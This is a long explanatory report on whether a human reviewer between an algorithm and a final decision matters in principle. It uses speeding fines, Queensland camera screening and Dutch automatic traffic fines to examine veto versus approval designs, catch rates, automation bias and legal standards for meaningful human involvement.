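# Algorithms that recommend and algorithms that decide: whether a human in between makes a difference in principle

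## From automatic fines to human review: the range of arrangements

Governments and companies use software to help decide who pays a fine, who receives a benefit, who gets a loan and who goes to prison. Some of these tools act by themselves, as when a roadside camera records a car's speed and number plate and a penalty notice is posted automatically. Others produce a recommendation, which is a score, flag, ranking or proposed result that takes effect only if a person acts on it. The reviewer is the person who receives the recommendation and can accept or reject it. The final decision is the act that changes someone's position, such as the fine, the refusal or the arrest, whether a person or software performs it.

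Many laws treat a decision differently depending on whether a person stands between the algorithm and the outcome. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on ...", and Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found similar default prohibitions in Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa. People disagree about whether human involvement should matter this much. Some hold that it makes the decision a different kind of act, while others hold that it affects only how good the outcome is, and doesn't always improve it.

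### One offence, five arrangements

Suppose a camera measures a car at 72 kilometres an hour where the limit is 60. The police could handle the reading in at least five ways.

1. With an automatic fine, the system matches the plate to an owner and sends the notice. No official looks at the case unless the driver appeals.
2. With a veto window, the system prepares the same notice and holds it for, say, two days. An officer can stop it in that time. If no officer does, it goes out.
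3. With required approval, the system flags the case and waits. Nothing reaches the driver until an officer approves the fine.
4. With a scored file, an officer gets the photographs, the driver's record and any letter the driver has written, and beside them a score for how serious the case looks. The officer decides on the whole file.
5. With a sorted queue, the tool only puts the day's cases in order, worst first. Officers work down the list and decide each case themselves.

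The officer with the scored file has the most obvious room for discretion, an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in light of the individual case. The officer might give a warning to a driver who was rushing a child to hospital. The automatic fine leaves no room for discretion until the driver appeals, which requires knowing that an appeal is possible and bothering to make one. Green nonetheless counts such later human review among the most common safeguards in laws on automated decisions.

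People who design and regulate such systems usually describe a human as "in the loop" when nothing takes effect until a person approves it, and "on the loop" when the output takes effect by default but a person can stop or change it. The phrases have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons. The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where it meant a circuit from a sensor through a controller to an actuator and back. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop now gives readers very little information about who controls what. That seems fair, since "in the loop" covers both an officer who studies a file for an hour and one who clicks through two hundred in a morning.

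### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) keep the two phrases but define them by the person's causal role instead of position. Their test amounts to removing the person and letting the process run. If the process can't produce a decision, the person's contribution is constitutive, a necessary step that they liken to a gate. If it still produces decisions, and the person could only have blocked or altered them, the contribution is corrective and acts on the process from outside, like a switch.

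Under required approval, no fine is issued until an officer approves it, however routine the approval becomes. Under a veto window, a fine takes effect unless an officer stops it. If an officer reads every case and agrees with every fine, drivers see no difference between the two arrangements. But if the officer is ill, no one is fined that day under required approval, while everyone the system flags is fined under the veto window. Baum and Laux add that an officer who uses the veto becomes a necessary cause of that outcome, so the difference between the arrangements lies in the cases where the officer does nothing.

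In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a human operator does everything. As *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* (2020) lists the higher levels, the computer first suggests alternatives, then narrows them down, then offers one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Higher still, it acts first and informs the operator afterwards, and at the top it ignores the operator altogether. The scale treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more increase in machine authority, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind there, because a human who says nothing blocks the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

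| Arrangement | If no officer acts | Officer's role | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fine | The fine stands | Corrective, on appeal only | 7 or higher |
| Veto window | The fine goes out | Corrective | 6 |
| Required approval | No fine | Constitutive | 5 |
| Scored file | No fine | Constitutive | 4 or lower |
| Sorted queue | No fine | Constitutive, for cases an officer reaches | No clear place |

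The sorted queue fits the scale badly because the scale measures how much authority the machine has over an action, and a sorting tool takes no action. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects more broadly that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions. With a speed camera, for example, the measurement can be wholly automatic while an officer keeps complete control over the fine.

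Corrections also differ in timing. Baum and Laux call a correction synchronous if it can come before the individual decision takes effect, as a veto can. A weekly audit of fines already sent is asynchronous, because it improves later fines without undoing those it reviews. In the third mode, which they call anticipatory, someone sets the system's operating limits in advance, such as how far over the speed limit a car must be to trigger the camera, and revises them based on results. An appeal doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because it can correct an individual fine, but only after the fine has taken effect.

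None of this measures how well anyone does the job. Required approval and the scored file have the same causal structure, but an officer with the whole file can reach an independent view, while one who sees only a flag and a button may have no other information to judge by. Baum and Laux acknowledge this. They reserve "human overseer" for a person who is prepared and placed to monitor the system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. They also hold that a well-run veto may protect people better than an approval that has become a formality, commonly called rubber-stamping, in which people approve outputs without assessing them.

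### When one process holds both kinds

Whether a person is a gate or a switch depends on the decision in question, and a single process usually contains several decisions. This matters most when a tool or a contractor screens out cases that the reviewer then never sees.

In Queensland, image-recognition software screens camera photographs for mobile phone and seatbelt offences, and people review what it flags. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024 (one photograph can count more than once because the software checks for both offences). It passed 2.7 million of them to staff at the private company that runs the system. Those staff sent 137,000 potential offences to the state's revenue office, where two people review each one. The process led to 114,000 fines that year.

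A human had to approve every one of those fines, so for the fined drivers there was a human in the loop in the strictest sense. For the other 98.7 per cent of assessments, the software made the final decision that nothing would happen. The contractor's employees did the same for more than 2.5 million further assessments that no public official saw. As an asynchronous correction, the transport department audits the system weekly to check that its results agree with human assessments.

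Drivers are unlikely to complain when software drops a case in their favour, but in hiring the dropped case is a rejection. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes an employer whose tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager reads the green applications properly, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* classifies the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button each time. The same manager, using the same tool, is therefore making human decisions about some applicants and passing on automated decisions about others.

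Binns and Veale identified this problem in European law some years earlier, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). A process may have adequate human input overall while some of the people subject to it get none, and an early automated step can rule out outcomes that the human at the end could otherwise have chosen. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thought the most significant difficulty was the law's focus on the final step alone, since earlier automated steps shape the options available to the person who takes it.

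The sorted queue also belongs here. It is the mildest of the five arrangements as long as officers get to the bottom of the list. If the camera produces a thousand cases and officers have time for two hundred, the ranking alone determines the outcome of the other eight hundred.

### Agreement rate and catch rate

A reviewer's agreement rate is the share of a tool's outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the catch rate is the share of the tool's wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. A high agreement rate doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping, though critics of human review often cite it as proof.

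Suppose a system gets 95 of every 100 proposed fines right. An officer who studies each file and never errs will accept those 95 and reject the five wrong ones, for an agreement rate of 95 per cent and a catch rate of 100 per cent. An officer who rejects five at random without opening any files will also have an agreement rate of 95 per cent, but a catch rate of about 5 per cent.

The catch rate needs a companion, because an officer who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as a problem in signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, and pairs the catch rate with the false-alarm rate, here the share of the tool's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Scoring catches alone "rewards suspicion". If e is the tool's error rate, c the catch rate and f the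 false-alarm rate, then

agreement rate = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c).

Many combinations of c and f give the same total. An officer who catches four of the five bad fines and wrongly rejects one good one also agrees with the system 95 times in 100. The standard measure of how well a reviewer tells good outputs from bad is d′ = z(c) − z(f), where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. It is about 3.1 for this officer and zero for the one who rejects at random.

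Queensland's figures show how much an agreement rate depends on the tool. The contractor's staff passed on about 5 per cent of what the software sent them, and about 83 per cent of what they passed on ended in a fine. The 5 per cent is low mostly because the software filters loosely. Auditors noted that the large number of human checks lets staff test more of the software's output while its accuracy improves. Neither figure measures the catch rate, which is the share of the software's errors that reviewers catch. Any office can calculate its agreement rate from a log, but to measure a catch rate, someone must independently establish which outputs were wrong, or plant known errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

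Where researchers have measured how often human reviewers catch errors, the rate depends on the tool as well as the person. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people reviewed false matches from four commercial face recognition systems. Even untrained reviewers caught some, but their detection rate fell by more than half at the strictest setting compared with looser ones, presumably because the few false matches that survive a strict setting are very good lookalikes. Working conditions matter too. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues list poor interfaces, too little time and gaps in training among the things that keep reviewers from noticing the relevant cues.

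Reviewers who read every file can still have a low catch rate because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, attributes part of this bias to the air of rationality or infallibility that a computer's recommendation may have. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the problem has so far been overlooked in the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

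### The questions at stake

Legally, the driver's case raises the question of who decided. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argue that "decision" should cover a recommendation that leads to a particular result for someone. On that reading, the flag on the driver's file could be a decision before any officer opens it. The ICO says that a human made the decision if the system merely applies a simple rule that the human set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. This position appears in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making, which was open for consultation until 29 May 2026. A speed limit with a fixed penalty looks rather like such a rule, although the same draft lists issuing a fine among the acts with legal effect.

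Someone has to answer for a mistake. In Queensland, the candidates would include the company that owns the cameras, the department that hired that company and the revenue office that issues the notice.

The safeguards depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision. Part 5 of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires that people subject to significant automated decisions receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties do not apply if there was meaningful human involvement, a legal standard that distinguishes real review from a formality and varies between laws. The ICO's draft calls for a review before the decision takes effect by someone with the authority to change it, and does not accept occasional spot checks. A driver whose fine was properly reviewed by an officer may therefore have fewer rights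 under these provisions than a driver who was fined automatically.

The moral questions only partly overlap with the legal ones. One is whether anyone is to blame for a wrong fine when the officer relied on a score, and whether officers accept the score partly to avoid blame, as Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests some do. Another is whether respect for the driver may require another person's attention, even if that person would reach the same result. There is also a question of fairness when some people get a human hearing and others in the same queue do not, or when two officers use their discretion differently on identical facts. Accuracy is the easiest to measure, since a reviewer improves on the tool only if the errors they catch outweigh the ones they add.

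## Arguments for and against a difference in principle

Both sides agree that a reviewer who catches errors is worth having, but they disagree about whether human involvement matters apart from that. If it does, two arrangements could produce exactly the same outcomes and still differ morally or legally, which would be a difference in principle.

### Answerability and the individual case

People who suffer a wrong decision usually want somebody to explain it, and perhaps to apologise, pay compensation or lose a job over it. Software can't do any of these things. Some conclude that a person must make every decision that someone may later have to answer for.

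That conclusion doesn't follow so directly, because the people who wrote the software, bought it or chose its settings can also explain themselves and pay. And a person at the end of the process may not be answerable in any serious sense. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of how people who oversee a drone see their own responsibility, moral responsibility typically requires that a person's actions led to the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. An officer who must approve every fine always meets the first condition, but doesn't meet the second if all they see is a flag and a button.

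Defenders of a difference in principle can reply that a designer answers for a rule but not for its application. The person who set a speed camera to trigger at ten kilometres an hour over the limit can explain why the threshold isn't five, but has never heard of the driver and can't explain why she got a fine instead of a warning. This matters only if there was something to decide about her in particular. If the penalty is fixed, "you were doing 72 in a 60 zone" is a complete explanation, and anyone in the department can give it.

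Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can provide individual justice, by which he means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A predictive tool can't do this, because it works by generalising from earlier cases. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give a medical example of what a tool may miss. A system that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion if the patient needs one. If the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate is wrong, and a doctor who knows about the refusal can correct it.

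Adding a variable to the system can solve the transfusion problem once somebody has noticed it. But no list of variables covers every circumstance that might turn out to matter, and until someone adds the missing variable, only a person who looks at the case will notice the circumstance it leaves out.

A more serious objection is that the law often makes special circumstances irrelevant. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, contrasts a numerical speed limit with a command to "drive reasonably". A driver can explain herself under the command, but the numerical limit fixes in advance which facts count. Huq adds that even an open standard, such as whether a defendant is dangerous, may develop predictable sub-rules once officials have applied it in hundreds or thousands of cases.

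Human judges may also provide less individual justice than the argument assumes. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, trained a separate machine-learning model on each judge's decisions to find out which variables mattered to that judge, and compared the outcomes of similar cases. In some cases the judges differed substantially, and similar defendants were treated unequally. Predictability alone wouldn't refute Binns, because a statistical model can't distinguish a judge who listened to a hundred pleas of hardship and rejected them all from one who never listened. Inconsistency is a stronger objection, and Binns himself acknowledges the difficulty. He says individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and becomes a source of inequity if only some people receive it. He had already warned, in a 2020 seminar called *Human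 judgements in AI loops*, that leaving patterns to the algorithm and problem cases to a human "may raise even more ethical questions than it resolves".

Consistency doesn't automatically favour the machine either. To treat like cases alike, someone must first decide which cases are alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* that where a society's background conditions are unjust, algorithms left to themselves have too crude a model of which cases are alike. A tool may treat two tenants with identical arrears the same even if one of them fell behind because employers discriminated against her.

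Individual justice is a good reason to involve a human where the law leaves room for discretion, but a weak one otherwise. It also requires the reviewer to consider the person affected, not just approve a flag.

### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment, by the same process and with the same consequences. They call this requirement role-reversibility. In their view, such judges decide with the thought "there but for the grace of god", and a community whose members judge one another this way governs itself. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants. A machine can't be a defendant, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

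A more accurate machine wouldn't weaken this argument. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that the argument gives a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines come to produce better results by every measure.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. A democracy may therefore need role-reversibility only while its judges are human. Speed cameras offer some support for this, since they will fine any legislator who set the limit, engineer who calibrated the camera or police officer who runs it, if that person speeds. A rule that binds its makers already provides much of the equality that role-reversibility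 protects, whoever or whatever applies the rule.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez reply that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. This is persuasive for a criminal sentence, but much less so for a fixed penalty that an officer has no power to waive, or when a judge adopts a risk score without thinking about the defendant. That judge could also be prosecuted one day, but the possibility doesn't influence the sentence.

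### The official named in the statute

Lawyers can make a more formal argument. If a statute gives a power to "the Commissioner" or "an authorised officer", that person must exercise it and may not delegate it. *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, a study of human oversight in European Union policy, says the law expects the official's discretion to supply proportionality and common sense and to prevent gross miscarriages of justice. It also expects a meeting with the official to let people feel heard. On this view, an official who issues whatever a tool proposes has failed to exercise the power, even if every result is right.

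Officials, however, routinely hand over their powers. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants may exercise powers that a statute gives to a minister, because no minister could take every decision personally. One can reply that civil servants take orders and face discipline, and that the minister answers to Parliament for what they do, whereas software is only equipment. But that reply depends on answerability, so it has the same problems as the earlier argument from answerability. A legislature can also authorise software to act. The rule against handing over a power can therefore determine whether a fine is lawful under a particular statute, but it can't show that the statute ought to require a person.

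### When the reviewer always agrees

If a reviewer would accept anything the tool proposed, the tool's output settles the result, and calling it a recommendation changes nothing for the person affected. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls such arrangements quasi-automation. In one of his examples, border searches, an algorithm combines airline passenger records with social media data to estimate how likely each traveller is to belong to some group of criminals, and police officers decide at what probability they will stop someone. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Officers are in theory free to ignore the algorithm's result, but he thinks it very unlikely that they would ignore a lead. He bases this view on conversations with people who know the practice, which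 is rather thin evidence. He also argues that rules written for purely automated decisions don't apply if a person approves the result, however little the person contributes, and this legal point doesn't depend on those conversations.

If a reviewer has always agreed with a tool, it may be that the tool has always been right and that the reviewer would have refused a bad recommendation. The claim that the recommendation is the decision is true only of reviewers who would have agreed whatever the tool recommended.

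Even where reviewers do just rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations, this shows only that a reviewer who adds nothing leaves the decision as automated as before, which is less than critics of the distinction sometimes suppose. Someone who believes that real human judgment matters in principle can accept this, and may well object to rubber-stamping more strongly than anyone else.

### A well-calibrated decision instead of a human one

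Huq goes further and denies that people have any general right to a human decision. His argument concerns high-volume decisions with enough past data to train a good predictive tool, such as welfare eligibility, hiring and bail, which excludes many matters that now go to trial. He starts by observing that no decision is purely a machine's, because designers use their discretion when they choose the type of model, select and label the data, and adjust the tool until its results satisfy them. A right to a human decision can then only be a right to human involvement after the tool has classified someone, and supporters of that right have to explain why the timing matters.

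Huq thinks that none of the usual explanations works:

- Accuracy doesn't favour people, because on tasks that both can do, the tools often make fewer errors. In any case, courts promise only an acceptable risk of error across all cases, and even "beyond reasonable doubt" tolerates some wrongful convictions.
- Dignity doesn't clearly favour people either. A claimant who appears before an official may hear a powerful stranger discuss her failings and rank her in a few minutes, and the stranger may simply dislike her.
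- Reasons for a machine's decision do exist. The designers supplied them in advance, and it may be harder to adjust those reasons afterwards to suit a result than to adjust a court's.

A preference for human judgment can also lead to worse results. Huq mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes. People made the choices instead, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

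Huq also addresses a difficult case, that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person investigated. Huq answers that Taylor's complaint should depend on whether the system was flawed, not on whether it erred in her case. If it was flawed, repairing it helps everyone, while reviewing cases one at a time takes resources away from testing and may delay the repair. He would typically give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than to a human one.

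Solove and Matsumi (2024) are sceptical of what they call the "Awful Human Argument", that people decide badly and machines can do better. They argue that algorithms change the nature of a decision. If so, comparing human and machine error rates may mean comparing answers to different questions, such as whether this claimant qualifies and whether people like her usually do. Huq's restriction to tasks that both people and tools can perform partly addresses this worry, but somebody still has to judge whether the tasks are the same.

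Huq's answer to Taylor is less satisfying, because a better system next year doesn't house her now. Universal review and system repair aren't the only options. An appeal to a person with power to correct the record would help her without requiring a reviewer in every case. The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan raises a different objection, tying the law's moral claim on citizens to their taking part in proceedings as responsible equals. Huq isn't persuaded that a legitimate state must involve people personally, but he concedes that he has no full response to Allan, and evidence about error rates couldn't settle their disagreement.

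### Who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, of which 20 restrict only decisions made "solely" by automated means. He reads most research as finding that people can't reliably do the checking these policies depend on. If so, the requirement gives an agency an excuse to adopt a faulty tool, since a person will supposedly catch the faults. When a fault gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the decision.

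The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Crootof and colleagues describe a naval example from 2017, when the American destroyer USS John McCain hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards. Helmsmen could then transfer steering control by accident, and the indicator showing which station was steering was too small for them to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system for its destroyers. A clerk who approves a tool's recommendations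 has less authority than a captain running a ship, but is exposed to blame in much the same way.

All this is evidence against sham review, but an agency might still be able to give its reviewers the time, information and authority to do the job. Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the case before anyone used the tool. Green also argues that governments shouldn't use some algorithms at all, even with a reviewer.

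### Control instead of location

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer an alternative to arguing about where the person is placed in the process. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) defines a system as the devices together with the people and procedures around them, and proposes that people control it if it meets two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Suppose a speed camera photographs an ambulance speeding to an emergency. If the service sends a fine, it isn't tracking the reasons for the speed limit, which allow for ambulances. If the software recognises emergency vehicles and drops the case, the service is tracking those reasons, even though nobody has looked at the photograph.

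The tracing condition requires that one can trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible. The officer who approves the fine could be such a person, and so could the engineer who set the camera's threshold.

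*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the two conditions to an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and denied someone food. The shop failed both, because the system took no account of the state's constitutional duty to ensure that people can eat, and nobody could identify a particular official or employee who was really answerable for the refusal. The theory gives no special status to the last human in the chain, because an automatic fine could meet both conditions while a fine that an officer approves without understanding it could fail both.

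Meaningful human control requires a system to track human reasons, but people's reasons differ, and a traffic camera placed where it will raise the most money may track the treasury's reasons perfectly. An organisation can also formally satisfy the tracing condition by naming a responsible engineer whom no driver will ever reach. And those who accept role-reversibility will object that even good control doesn't address their concern, which is whether whoever makes the decision could also be subject to one like it.

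Crootof and colleagues also shift the question from where the person is to what the person is for. They disagree among themselves about how good machines are, and take no side on which decisions to delegate to them. They criticize what they call the MABA-MABA trap, named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators fall into it when they find something that an algorithm does badly, add a human who does it well, and forget that the combination has problems that neither had alone. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that regulators might want a human to fill, and one person may fill several. This report adds the examples from speeding fines.

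| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit the result to the situation, counter bias | An officer spots a misread number plate |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A supervisor halts all fines from a broken camera |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the result more legitimate | An officer writes out why the fine stands |
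| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected | Someone listens to the driver |
| Accountability | Carry liability or censure | A named officer signs the notice |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent other people and human values | An officer represents the public's sense of what is reasonable |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No notice goes out before an officer opens the file |
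| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | The office keeps its clerks |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | A clerk explains the notice by telephone |

The roles require very different things. An officer who never catches an error fails in the corrective role but may still do well in the dignitary one, and the accountability role, on the most cynical reading, requires only a name on a form. A law that requires "a human" without specifying which of these roles the human should fill provides no way to judge whether the human is succeeding.

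### Real and apparent reviewers

Some of these roles depend on what the affected person believes. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) therefore classify systems by whether a human has meaningful influence over individual cases and whether a human appears to, which gives four possible combinations.

Visible human involvement has been called manifest humanity, as when a doctor uses an imaging machine to reach a diagnosis. If no human is involved and nobody thinks one is, the system is fully automated. A lottery is an example, and people may prefer it to be automated because they don't want anyone deciding who deserves to win.

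In the other two combinations, the human role is not what it appears to be. In "skeuomorphic humanity", a person appears to have a say in the decision but has none. The name comes from the word for designs that imitate an older object, such as the shutter click on a phone camera. For example, a clerk at a vehicle registration office tells a customer that she needs her insurance card on paper, not on her phone. The customer pleads with the clerk, who sympathises but has no authority to make an exception. In "faux automation", a hidden person does work that appears to be automated. Expensify, an app that makes expense reports, appeared to read receipts by machine, until it emerged in 2017 that contract workers were transcribing some of them.

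People who are wrong about whether a human or software made a decision may direct their effort or blame at the wrong target. A customer at a counter spends her effort persuading someone who can't help her. Users who believe that software removed their post blame the software, when the fault may lie with the human moderators or the rules they follow. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think this confusion also hampers public debate, because citizens can't decide whether to automate something if they don't know whether it is already automated. They accept that appearances can be valuable in themselves. A care robot that seems human may comfort a patient, and judges must step aside if they merely appear partial. But a driver who receives a letter signed by an officer will reasonably assume that the officer could have decided otherwise. If that is false, the letter has misled her even if the fine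 is correct.

### Two offices and a thousand fines

Suppose two offices each send out the same 1,000 speeding fines, all of them correct. The first office is fully automatic. In the second, an officer reads every file and would have stopped any wrong fine, but there were none. Is there a moral difference between the two offices?

One difference is the risk the drivers faced. If each proposed fine has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. The first office was therefore moderately lucky, and over many such batches it will send out an average of one wrong fine per batch, while the second office didn't depend on luck. The first office's drivers can reasonably complain about this risk, just as parents can complain about a swimming pool that has no lifeguard even if every child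 got out safely.

Baum and Laux analyse this type of case. If the officer in the second office has only a veto, watching without intervening makes no causal difference to any of the fines. They argue that watching still serves a purpose, because it certifies each fine and changes what would have happened to a defective one. If the officer has to approve each fine, the officer is also a cause of all 1,000.

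In a hypothetical third office, a second program checked the first one's work and would also have stopped any wrong fine. Its drivers were as well protected from wrong fines as those in the second office, so the difference between these two offices can't be protection against error. The same is true of the original two offices if the tool never errs. The remaining difference is that in the second office another person considered each driver's case.

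How much the officer's attention matters depends on what the officer was free to do. If the only question was whether the car exceeded the limit, the attention added little beyond the check, and it would be hard to argue that anyone had wronged the third office's drivers. If the officer could have let someone off, only the second office's drivers had a person who could have shown them mercy and who might one day receive the same letter. For a small fixed fine, it may be reasonable to decide that this isn't worth an officer's salary. If the penalty were prison, the lack of attention would be serious even if all 1,000 sentences were correct.

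A fourth office employs an officer who approves every proposal without reading it. Its drivers ran the same risk as those in the first office and received no more attention, although their letters are signed. Its log shows 1,000 proposals and 1,000 approvals, the same as the second office's. An auditor could distinguish these two offices only by planting an error in a proposal and checking whether the officer catches it.

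## Traffic cameras: automatic speeding fines and fines checked by officers

A driver caught speeding by a Dutch camera usually gets a fine that no official has considered individually. The camera measures the car's speed and photographs its number plate. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that police staff entered the data, and computers at the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB) turned them into fines and posted them without human intervention. If nobody stopped the driver, the fine goes to the vehicle's registered keeper. The amount comes from a fixed list, so driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast costs the same whatever the reason.

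The Dutch law behind these fines dates from 1990. Before then, the police or a prosecutor offered the driver a settlement under criminal law. Many drivers ignored the offer, and each unpaid case then took up the time of prosecutors and judges. The new law replaced the offer with a fine that stands unless the recipient appeals. *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025), the first full evaluation of the law, reports that the Netherlands issued nearly eight million of these fines in 2024, most of them for speeding offences detected by automatic systems. Enforcement officers still formally impose every fine.

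A recipient can appeal to the public prosecutor and then to a subdistrict court. According to the CJIB's *Do you disagree with the Subdistrict Court's ruling?*, they can appeal further only if the fine was more than €70 or the court ruled the earlier appeal inadmissible.

### Four reasons to accept an automatic fine

Many people who would object to an automatic prison sentence accept an automatic speeding fine. The usual reasons are that the rule is simple, a machine can measure the car's speed, the penalty is small and the driver can appeal. The committee that advises the Dutch government on which offences belong under the 1990 law applies a similar test. An offence should be ethically neutral and objectively verifiable, and should not have caused injury or damage.

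The rule is simple enough for a driver to understand, but turning it into software takes more choices than one might expect, as an experiment described below showed.

A camera can measure speed better than an officer can judge it by eye, but a speed and a number plate don't establish who was driving. Dutch law avoids this problem by holding the registered keeper liable, which occasionally penalises the wrong person. In Rechtbank Noord-Holland's *ECLI:NL:RBNHO:2023:14077* (2023), a court ruling on a traffic fine, the recipient had reported his scooter stolen before the offence. An appeal to the prosecutor had failed, but at the hearing the prosecutor's representative accepted that the fine was wrong, and the judge cancelled it.

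It is less clear that the penalties are small. Driving 5 kilometres an hour too fast in a built-up area cost one recipient €45 in 2022, according to Rechtbank Noord-Nederland's *ECLI:NL:RBNNE:2024:5261* (2024). But de Wilde and Nauta found that the rates had risen by more than 220 per cent since 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 70 per cent. Governments raised the rates partly to close budget gaps. A late fine rises by 50 per cent after the first reminder and the new total doubles after the second, so €100 becomes €150 and then €300. The collection agency now offers payment plans for amounts of €75 or more, but the evaluation found that the surcharges add unnecessarily to the debts of vulnerable people.

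Appeals correct some fines. In 2023, recipients appealed to the prosecutor against just over 6 per cent of all fines under the law, and a third of those appeals succeeded, so about 2 per cent of fines were successfully appealed at this stage. This isn't the system's error rate, because some people pay a wrong fine to avoid the trouble of contesting it, and the figure includes fines that didn't come from cameras. Fewer than 1 per cent of fines reached a court, which charges no fee but requires the recipient to deposit security before the hearing.

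A government can raise the penalty or make appeals harder without changing the camera. The reasons that justified an automatic fine in 1990 may therefore not justify one more than three times as large, even if the camera measures speed just as reliably.

### From the patrol car to the software

Before 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a speeding driver could give only a warning, depending on the impression the driver made. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver didn't pay, a prosecutor reviewed the case and could lower the fine or drop the case. A judge might then consider it a third time. Bovens and Zouridis call organisations that work like this street-level bureaucracies, borrowing the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for officials who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion.

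They distinguish two later stages. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through software that leaves them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and most of the remaining staff maintain it, manage it or answer questions from the public.

The old discretion could be unfair. Bovens and Zouridis also studied Dutch student grants, where officials once had great freedom to set the amount. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department might see a student arrive by car and conclude that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study. Software can't use such information against anyone if it never receives it.

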